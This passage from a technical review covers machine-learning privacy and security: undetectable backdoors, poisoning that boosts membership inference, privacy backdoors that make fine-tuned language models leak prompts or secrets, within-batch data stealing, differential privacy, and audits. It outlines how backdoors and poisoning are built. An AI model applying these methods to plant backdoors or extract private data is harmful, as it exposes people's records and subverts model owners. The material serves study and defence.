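Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better detection tools cannot find every backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because applications with exactly those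 alterations almost never occur by chance.

Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr(D flags h̃) − Pr(D flags h)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A difference is negligible if, as the problem grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that size. In practice, the test flags backdoored and honest models equally often, so the bank can't use the result to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

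The first theorem applies to any classifier but assumes the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do.

In the second theorem, the bank can inspect the parameters and the training data. The company uses the normal training method on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. For the first, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. For the second, it assumes that there is no efficient way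 to find a densely connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so no efficient test can certify every model as clean. This is narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible. Their second theorem does not cover deep networks, and neither shows that ordinary poisoning creates undetectable backdoors. Microsoft's scanner found most of the poisoned models in its test.

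They also prove that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. A bank could instead require proof that the company followed the agreed training method, including an honest source of random numbers. This is much harder if the bank also relies on the company to design the method.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that can provably neutralise even undetectable backdoors. It compares them to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

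The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answers follow a linear function f through zero, so that for any u

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

If the defender suspects that someone has tampered with the input x, the defender picks u at random, runs the model on x + u and u instead of x, and subtracts the second output from the first. An attacker who chose x could not have known u in advance. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The defender makes five attempts with different random values of u and takes the middle answer. This answer is wrong only if at least three attempts fail, which has a probability of less than one in 10,000.

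In the real construction, the inputs must be chosen more carefully, so that each one looks like an ordinary case on which the model is usually right. The method works without access to the parameters or assumptions about how the attacker built the backdoor.

The proofs assume that the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitably simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows such a formula for diagnosing pneumonia from the pixels of an X-ray, so the hospital could not use these methods as they stand. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a similar contest in which the defender can inspect the model and the attacker cannot choose the input. They found that defence was possible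 in some cases and impossible in others.

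## What happens when the attacks are combined?

Most research on membership inference and model inversion starts with an honestly trained model. An attacker who can also tamper with training, as in a backdoor attack, can make the model leak far more about its training data.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) extends the membership game by letting the attacker add some records to the training set before training. Afterwards, the attacker can only query the finished model.

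The attacker needs to add copies of the target record that make the original's presence matter more. Adding only correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was in the training data. The clearest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the few training records most similar to a new one and returns their majority label. Suppose it uses three neighbours and the target is an X-ray labelled "pneumonia". The attacker adds one copy labelled "pneumonia", another labelled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "healthy".

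| Was the original in the training data? | Labels of the three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | pneumonia, pneumonia, healthy | pneumonia |
| No | pneumonia, healthy, healthy | healthy |

The original casts the deciding vote, so the answer reveals membership with certainty, provided that no other record is as close.

For neural networks, the attacker adds several copies of the target example to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier with a large effect. For one photograph of a ship, models trained without poisoning gave the right label a confidence of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the correctly labelled original and at most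 2.4% for the others.

The table shows how much poisoning helped different attacks. The figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, except in the last row.

| Attack | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA on CIFAR-10, 8 copies | 7% | 59% |
| LiRA on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images hardest to attack, 4 copies | 0.1% | 43% |
| One confidence cut-off for all CIFAR-10 images, no reference models, 16 copies | 0.1% | 43% |
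| Inferring gender from census records, 16 copies | 1% | 30% |
| Median guesses to find a six-digit number in a language model's training text, 64 poisoned passages | 9,018 | 230 |

The second row matters most for ordinary people, because unusual records tend to be the most exposed in an honestly trained model, and an attacker can make an ordinary record unusual. The census result also bears on the objection that attribute inference is just imputation. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than imputation, but with four or more poisoned copies it did better.

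Eight copies are only 0.03% of the training set, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once, so they added 2,000 poisoned images to 25,000 clean ones. They got similar results with 50 targets. They did not try to hide the copies, and a developer could find them by looking for identical records with conflicting labels. The attacker must choose the targets before training and know roughly what their records look like. For the six-digit number, the attacker also chose the text that came before it.

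*TabPATE* (2026) found a similar effect when the private records were examples in a model's prompt instead of its training data. With 20 mislabelled copies, the average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.96. The benefit varied a lot between datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 99.8% of members among German credit records but only 15% among blood donor records.

### Pretrained models that leak what they learn later

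In April 2024, two papers with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* described attackers who tamper with a pretrained model but never touch the private data. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean records. This use of "backdoor" is broader than usual, because fine-tuning activates the hidden behaviour without a user having to enter a trigger.

In *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), the attacker lists the records whose membership they want to test, then trains an image model to do badly on them while keeping its ordinary performance. When the victim fine-tunes the model, its loss falls on the listed records that are in the victim's data and stays high on the others. For language models, the reverse worked better. The attacker first trains the model to memorise every listed record, and fine-tuning then reinforces the ones in the victim's data while the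 model starts to forget the rest.

In a test on medical notes, membership inference found 93.3% of members in a tampered model at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.4% in an untampered one. The targets were 75 invented sentences, each linking a fake patient to a rare disease. In a test on personal details, the attack found 87% of the members it had targeted and about 66% of similar members it had not, so the attacker may not need an exact list. Fine-tuning through a LoRA adapter cut the 87% to 33%, and combining LoRA with a heavily compressed model cut it to 5%.

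Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, made the model store whole records in its parameters. As in gradient inversion, the update to a neuron can contain the record that caused it, but later updates normally blur this trace. They prepared neurons that respond to very few records and switch off after the first record that activates them, so the trace survives until the end of training. They then read dozens of images and sentences from the finished parameters. With black-box access, they could tell with certainty whether the victim had used a chosen record, but they could recover whole records only from simple models.

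These traps are fragile. Feng and Tramèr tested them only on classifiers whose owners fine-tuned every parameter, and the tampering reduced accuracy. A trap that failed to switch off could ruin the model. The reported results for larger models come from runs where this did not happen.

A later attack needs only a chatbot's text output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to repeat prompts from their training data when given a special instruction. After a victim fine-tuned such a model, the same instruction made it output prompts from the victim's data. In the most successful realistic test, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 prompts exactly, rising to 94.9% when the attacker knew their opening words. The attack relies on the model being fine-tuned to predict prompts as well as responses, which is the default in several popular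 tools.

Tampered code is another route. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to make models memorise secrets such as access keys during offline fine-tuning. They cite a count of over 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically.

### Stealing from other users in the same batch

A backdoor can also expose data that people submit to a model after training. Many services process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware, but each answer should depend only on its own request.

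Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) broke this separation in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by adding a few operations to a model's architecture that act only when the attacker's request contains a trigger. The attacker can then receive another user's answer or replace it with a different one. Both attacks work whenever the trigger is present, because the model copies data from one place in the batch to another.

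The attacker can also get the other user's question by steering the model into repeating it at the start of the answer. With steering at the best place in each network, three language models repeated the question 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without steering. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, so the method is better for eavesdropping on strangers than for spying on a particular person.

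Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove that a model keeps requests apart. It numbers the users and follows their data through every operation. For each value, it records only the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. When an operation combines values with the labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets the label

(min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). Combining it with a value from user 5 gives (3, 5), and no later combination can make the two numbers equal again. The model passes if every output has only its own user's number.

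Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files and proved that 361 were safe. In another 269, requests could affect each other, apparently by accident. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save computation and sets the size of the rounding steps from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from −1 to 1 and there are 256 levels, the steps are about 0.008. If another user's data contains a value of 10, the steps grow to about 0.043, which slightly changes the first user's results. The researchers think this leak may be hard to exploit.

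The other 1,050 files got neither verdict. The checker needs a rule for every operation in a model and can't handle data whose size varies during use. Each proof also covers only the input sizes tested, so a backdoor that responds to a different size could go undetected. Even a complete proof would show only that requests stay separate, so the model could still contain a backdoor that changes a user's own answer.

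### Membership scores as a tool for extraction

Attackers who extract training data often use membership scores to choose among candidate texts. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested how much the choice of score matters. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open language model, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations of each. When they picked the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability, it matched the original text exactly for up to 50.7% of passages. More elaborate membership scores did slightly better at best, and some did worse.

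Reference models can help more. When Tramèr and colleagues searched for the six-digit number, their unpoisoned target model assigned higher probability to common numbers such as 123456, as any language model would. To correct for this, they subtracted the average of two reference models' scores from the target model's score, which cut the typical number of guesses by a factor of 16. None of the scores that Al Sahili and colleagues compared used a reference model.

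A membership score can help rank candidates, but it doesn't show which records can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction. If training raises the probability of each of a passage's 50 tokens from 0.20 to 0.25, the whole passage becomes about 70,000 times as likely. A membership attack could detect that change, but the passage's probability is still only about 10⁻³⁰, so the model will practically never produce it. Conversely, a model may reproduce a famous speech whether or not it was trained on one particular copy. A low membership score is therefore poor evidence that a record can't be extracted.

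### Planted records as evidence

Microsoft's scanner finds triggers by using the poisoned training data that a model has memorised. Data owners can use memorisation in a similar way by planting distinctive records, such as the random number that Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding in a web page.

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The model's developers included the planted sequences in its training data. The traps made it possible to detect the use of documents even though a model of this kind might not memorise enough of them without traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) studies traps that are near-duplicates of each other, which are harder to remove than exact copies.

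More recent methods are designed to survive paraphrasing or to work on images. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after someone has paraphrased the whole text. For image generators, *SpectralCanary* (2026) has the owner choose one image as a canary and later look for a faint trace of it in a suspect model's output. The model does not need to reproduce any training image.

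*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) overstates the reliability of planted marks when it describes them as an indisputable way to verify the use of data, because a developer may have obtained the marked text from somebody else's copy. The paper also calls for marks that are harder to remove. Removing a mark would hide the use of data but would not create a false accusation.

Ordinary membership tests are easier to mislead. *What Really is a Member?* tested its poisoning attack on Pythia models during fine-tuning. In one experiment, a text counted as a member if it shared a seven-token phrase with the training data. The planted texts reduced the best test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.089, so the test ranked non-members above members about 91% of the time. The paper also proves that

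advantage without poisoning + advantage with poisoning ≤ δ

where each advantage is a total over all possible cut-offs, and δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of real members or non-members. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a test with an advantage of 0.3 on clean data has an advantage of −0.3 or less on poisoned data. A more accurate test is therefore easier to turn against its user. The attack is not effortless, since the experiments planted ten texts for each false accusation.

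### When the training process is not honest

A privacy audit of a model trained on unpoisoned data can underestimate the risk if outsiders contribute data. A hospital might find that it is hard to tell whether a patient's X-ray was used in training, but a contributor could make it easier by adding a few mislabelled copies of the X-ray before the next training run.

Cryptography does not solve this problem. Secure multiparty computation lets two hospitals train a joint model without showing each other their records, and it guarantees that neither learns more than the finished model reveals. A hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still choose its own data so that the model reveals more. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this by having one party supply half of the data and give all of it the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of the other party's members that LiRA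 found rose from 9% to 16%.

Differential privacy still limits the leak when someone has tampered with the data or the pretrained model, but a weak guarantee is unsafe when the developer does not trust the model's supplier. Developers often accept a weak guarantee because they expect real attacks to fall well short of the theoretical limit, but Feng and Tramèr came close to that limit with a tampered model.

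The model's owner may be dishonest too. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that an owner can forge a training log that makes the same model appear to have been trained without a disputed record. A court or auditor using the owner's log to check a membership claim would need independent evidence that the log is genuine.

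## Which defences work against which attack?

No single defence stops all three attacks, and one that protects the training data may do nothing about a backdoor.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible models,

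Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from the random numbers that training uses. When ε is 0.1, adding a patient's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The number δ allows for a very small chance of a bigger leak.

Developers usually get this guarantee from DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each step runs as follows:

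1. Pick a batch of records at random and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ · C to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the batch size B and adjust the parameters by a small multiple of the result.

The adjustment is therefore proportional to

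(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Clipping matters most for unusual records. If the clipping limit C is 1 and an unusual X-ray has a gradient of length 20, clipping divides its influence on the model by 20, and the noise hides much of what remains. Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε grows and the developer has to track the total. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google trained a language model with a billion parameters this way. Each batch had about 518,000 text sequences, the noise multiplier σ was 0.61, and the final ε was 2.

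The limit on membership inference follows from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which an attack would call a certain patient a member. The chance of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate if the patient's record was in the training data and its false-positive rate if it was not, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. If the training data included 10,000 of a city's one million people, the attack would correctly identify at most 27 of them and wrongly flag 990 others. The limit also applies to future attacks and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, to poisoned training data.

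### From membership to reconstruction

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one formula covers all three risks in their title (re-identification means singling out one person's record):

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's chance of being right without the model. At each false-positive rate, f gives the smallest share of members that any membership attack must miss. An attacker who could guess a secret 1% of the time therefore does no better with the model than the best membership attack does at a false-positive rate of 1%. For a single pair of ε and δ,

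1 − f(b) = min{1, e^ε · b + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − b)}

The table applies this formula with a negligible δ.

| Highest possible success | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 99.97% |
| Guessing a gene, if the baseline is 40% | 78% | 92% | 99.98% |
| Reconstructing a record, if the baseline is one in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

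A weak differential privacy guarantee can be useless against membership inference and still make it very hard to reconstruct a whole record. Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which even an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction attacks.

These figures are upper bounds, and a more exact analysis lowers them. The state-level results of the 2020 US Census have an ε of 10.6. The standard upper bound on an attribute attack's gain over its baseline is then more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues lowered that bound to 52 points by using the whole curve f instead of one pair of ε and δ.

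The formula assumes that the attacker already knows every other record in the training data, so the baseline includes whatever those records show about genes and doses. Differential privacy does not hide such patterns, which is why Jayaraman and Evans could still infer patients' ethnicity from a model trained with it.

### Poisoned records

A limit on the influence of one record also limits one poisoned record. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) showed that private training resists an attacker who can poison only a few items, but that the protection weakens as the attacker adds more. For k records, ε becomes kε. Leaving out δ,

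Pr(outcome with k poisoned records) ≤ e^(kε) · Pr(outcome without them)

With ε = 1 and the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, the factor is e^250, or about 10^108. A bound that large is useless because no probability can exceed 1. With ε = 0.01, the factor would be about 12, so an outcome that had a 1% chance without the poison would have at most a 12% chance with it. But 0.01 is 200 times stricter than VaultGemma's ε, and VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, of which the 250 documents would fill at least 410.

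DP-SGD can weaken a backdoor even where the bound gives no guarantee. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested DP-SGD on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that classified 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poisoned records | No defence | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
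| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group bound. The bound predicts the right trend, but it can't explain the defence's success against 67 records, because with ε = 1 it already allows that many records to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 10^29. Work by Hong and colleagues, summarised in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), offers a better explanation. Poisoned records tend to produce long gradients that point in unusual directions, so clipping and noise weaken their effect. When thousands of these gradients point the same way, clipping each one is no longer enough.

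Results also differ between studies. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the early results of DP-SGD against backdoors unpromising. A developer who needs differential privacy anyway may get some protection from small-scale poisoning, but should not rely on that protection.

### One patient, many records

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If a hospital protects each X-ray with ε = 1 and a patient has ten X-rays, the patient's ε is 10, which raises the allowed factor from about 2.7 to about 22,000. Knolle and colleagues found in their follow-up that models can recognise a patient across records, so the hospital should treat all of a patient's records as one unit and clip their combined gradient.

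Differential privacy is harder to apply to text from the web. Google sampled some documents up to seven times for VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee counts each copy separately, so a short document with seven copies has an ε of 14. Kulynych and colleagues add that one person's details can appear in many different documents, so a guarantee for each document does not protect the person as well.

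### What differential privacy costs

VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without it. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, they scored 39% and 61%. The comparison is not exact, because Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. But Google found no memorised text when it prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages.

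Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models produce more false claims than non-private ones. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of claims from VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have trained on those articles.

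The guarantee itself may be the cause, because a model that can't depend on any one record has trouble learning a fact that few records contain. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by teaching GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even at 60. The test used only five facts at each frequency and a small, old model, so the exact thresholds may not hold more generally.

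In a hospital, the fact a doctor needs may be a rare one. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that developers should judge private medical models by whether they remain safe for clinical use, rather than by general language scores.

Better calculations of how much noise is needed can recover some of the lost accuracy. In a test with GPT-2, Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise for the same limit on risk, and accuracy at classifying sentiment rose from 52% to 70%.

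### Limits on outputs and queries

A developer can round the confidence scores, hide them, or train the model to be less confident, as *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) proposes. Hiding the scores takes little effort but does not stop label-only attacks.

A limit of 100 queries per user would stop the label-only attack that needs about 2,500 queries per record, but not the one from Peng and colleagues, which needs a single query. Limits help more against extraction. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 100 attempts give less than a 10% chance. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit, and one who has the model's parameters can ignore it. Query limits do little against a backdoor, because one triggered input may be enough.

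Filters can check a model's inputs and outputs. An output filter can block known passages of private text, but *SoK*, the 2025 review of privacy technologies, warns that users may get around such filters with carefully written prompts. Against backdoors, Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, an input filter that uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words. It held the attack success rate to about 8% or less at every level of poisoning, including the 3,367 records that defeated DP-SGD, and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The trigger "cf" is easy for such a filter to catch, but one that reads like normal text, such as the name of a city, would probably get through.

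### Changes to training

Repeated records are easier to detect and extract, so removing duplicates reduces both risks with little downside. It also counters poisoning that uses identical mislabelled copies, but not a backdoor attack that uses 250 different documents written around the same trigger.

**Regularisation** is the general name for measures against overfitting. Besides the standard precautions, Jebreel and Sánchez tested transfer learning, in which the developer starts from a model already trained on other data. It weakened LiRA further and made the models more accurate. These measures are therefore a sensible first step, but not all of them work. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, cite evidence that label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly uncertain labels, can reduce overfitting and still increase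 leakage. Regularisation is also a poor defence against backdoors, because a trigger works on new inputs as well as on the training data and so doesn't depend on overfitting.

**Unlearning** removes a record's influence from a trained model, for example when a patient asks a hospital to delete their record. The most reliable method is to retrain without the record, and SISA does this with less computation. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote, so deleting a record means retraining only one of them. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters, which is faster but may leave traces of the record.

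An attacker who kept a copy of the model from before unlearning can compare it with the new one, which is a nearly ideal reference model for the deleted record. Unlearning can also remove a backdoor, but only if the defender finds nearly all the poisoned records. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, finding 90% of the 673 poisoned records would have left 67, enough for an almost perfect attack.

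In federated learning, the joint model still learns from every hospital's records, so anyone who can query it can attack it as before. Exchanging updates adds the risk of gradient inversion and lets a dishonest participant send poisoned updates, which the others can't check against the data behind them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a defence that clips each participant's update and adds noise, but it assumes that the attacker controls only a few participants. Noise also stopped Shrikanth and colleagues' gradient inversion attack, so federated learning is a better defence when combined with differential privacy.

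### The origin of data and models

The most direct protection against a backdoor is to know where the data, code and parameters came from. A cryptographic signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose an altered copy of a public model, but it wouldn't reveal that the publisher had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text. Aroua and colleagues report that public repositories still lack strong signing, good records of origin and automatic checks for backdoors. A buyer who can't establish a model's origin has to rely on the scanners and removal methods, which miss some backdoors.

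Checking where a pretrained model came from also protects against models that someone has altered to leak the data they are later trained on. It does not reduce leakage from ordinary memorisation, because signing an unaltered model does not change how much it leaks.

### When one defence weakens another

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training. The developer alters each training image slightly so that it fools the current model, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that adversarial training makes membership easier to infer. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the membership inference attack rose from 57% to 76%, and its advantage from 0.15 to 0.51. Across six such defences and three datasets, the largest increase in advantage was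 4.5-fold.

Adversarial training makes a model give the same answer when a training image is slightly altered, which gives each training image more influence on the model. This stability carries over poorly to new images. One model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered new ones. Song and colleagues used this gap for membership inference by altering the candidate image and checking whether the model was still confident.

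Using LiRA, Li and colleagues later confirmed that adversarially trained models leak more membership information than ordinarily trained ones, but found that among adversarially trained models, greater robustness did not mean more leakage. Waheed and colleagues found that adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference, whose accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on census data.

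For class reconstruction, the conflict looks stronger. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which adversarial training made models easier to invert. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested 13 kinds of face-recognition model, nine of which had defences against inversion. They changed the standard attack's loss function and multiplied its step size by ten. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the intended person in the reconstructions.

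| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 97% |
| Trap-MID | 40% | 87% |
| TL-DMI | 15% | 46% |
| NegLS | 11% | 69% |

Much of the apparent privacy arose because the attack had got stuck. After the correction, and with a second classifier judging the faces, models that resisted evasion better also tended to leak more recognisable faces. This is probably because robust models rely on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, and reconstruction needs the same features. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making evasion easier.

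Reducing memorisation may also make a model harder to investigate. Differential privacy would probably weaken Microsoft's scanner and hidden canaries, since both rely on memorised text.

### What a privacy audit can establish

An audit attacks a model on purpose and measures what leaks. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe an open-source audit tool from Meta that includes LiRA, RMIA and extraction tests. It turns the membership bound around to estimate ε from an attack's results:

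ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack finds 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If the difference is too large to be chance, a developer who promised an ε of 1 has made a mistake. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) detected potential violations of such promises in existing software.

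A low result proves much less, because the attack may have been weak. On the same CIFAR-10 model, Melis and colleagues got an ε of 2.37 from the full version of LiRA and 1.11 from the weaker offline version, using seven reference models for each. Attacks also keep improving, so a model that passed an audit last year might fail one this year. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a true-positive rate more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

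PrivacyGuard can also overestimate a leak, because one of its methods computes a confidence interval for ε at many cut-offs and reports the highest upper bound. That is a cautious choice for a developer, but it would be poor evidence that somebody had broken a privacy promise.

The settings matter for extraction too. Melis and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on 10,000 Enron emails. When the model always chose the most likely token, it reproduced the next 50 tokens of 4.5% of the emails. With random sampling, only 1.4% had more than a 50% chance of being reproduced in one attempt, but 6.8% had more than a 1% chance. An audit that tried each email once would miss most of the emails in that larger group.

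A good average result also cannot reassure a particular patient. Rezaei and Liu found that the false-positive rate among non-members from the same subgroups as the flagged members could be several thousand times the overall rate.

The audit tool Amulet covers all three attack families and can test how a defence against one attack affects another, but it includes only a few representative attacks of each kind. PrivacyGuard does not test for backdoors, ML Privacy Meter covers only membership inference, and DP-Auditorium checks differentially private algorithms for errors. PANAME, a French library, is another audit tool.

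### The defences compared

| Defence | Membership inference | Model inversion | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for each patient | Proven limit, strong only if ε is small | Limits what a patient's own record adds, but not general patterns | Can weaken a few dozen poisoned records; no useful guarantee against hundreds |
| Coarser outputs and query limits | Stop some attacks, but not the best label-only ones | Slow down extraction and black-box reconstruction | Almost no effect |
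| Input and output filters | Little effect | Block known passages, but users may get around them | Can remove triggers that look out of place |
| Removing duplicates | Helps with repeated records | Helps against extraction | Catches only identical poisoned records |
| Regularisation | Often helps, at little or no cost | Helps where the leak comes from memorisation | Little effect |
| Unlearning | Protects deleted records if complete | Removes the record, but not patterns in other people's data | Works if the defender finds nearly all the poison |
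| Federated learning alone | Finished model as exposed as before | Finished model as exposed as before, with gradient inversion as an added risk | Gives dishonest participants a way in |
| Control over origin | Stops tampered models that increase leakage, but not ordinary leakage | Stops tampered models that increase leakage, but not ordinary leakage | Most direct protection, if the source itself is clean |
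| Adversarial training | Usually increases leakage | Tends to make faces easier to reconstruct | Designed for evasion instead |

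## How does the attack surface grow as models make more consequential decisions?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can observe or influence it. When a hospital, lender or insurer gives a model more responsibility, the attack surface often grows because more companies supply the system's parts and more people receive its answers. Each successful attack may also do more harm, even if the attack surface stays the same. Dropping a supplier reduces the attack surface, while having a person check large payments limits the harm without reducing the attack surface.

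### One backdoor in two systems

Suppose the same backdoor is in an app that sorts holiday photos and in a system that approves insurance claims. The expected harm per year is

harm = N · q · m · L

where N is the number of decisions per year, q is the share of them that an attacker can trigger, m is the share of the resulting errors that human review misses, and L is the loss per error. The numbers in the table are invented.

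| | Photo-sorting app | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year (N) | 500 million | 2 million |
| Share an attacker can trigger (q) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of errors that review misses (m) | 100% | 90% |
| Loss per error (L) | $0.01 | $4,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $500 | $720,000 |

The attacker causes 50,000 errors in a photo app and only 200 in an insurer's claims system, but the total harm from the claims errors is 1,440 times as large.

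The harm can also grow even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the insurer's staff used to read every recommendation and caught 80% of the bad ones, so m was 20% and the expected harm was $160,000. The insurer then lets the model pay claims directly, and staff check only one claim in ten. Even if they recognise every bad claim they check, m rises to 90% and the expected harm to $720,000.

In practice, q would be higher for the claims system than for the photo system. Nobody gains much from a misfiled photo, but a claimant who knows the trigger gets paid and can sell it to others. If ten times as many claims carried the trigger, the loss would be $7.2 million. Requiring a person to examine every claim above $1,000 would push attackers towards smaller claims, and 200 of those would cost at most $180,000.

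The formula leaves out harm that has no price, such as the exposure of a diagnosis. It also assumes that someone has planted the backdoor.

### Narrower training data

A model that makes a specialised decision often learns from data about a narrow group of people. For example, a lender that wants to predict which debtors will keep to a new repayment plan trains its model on data about people who have already fallen behind.

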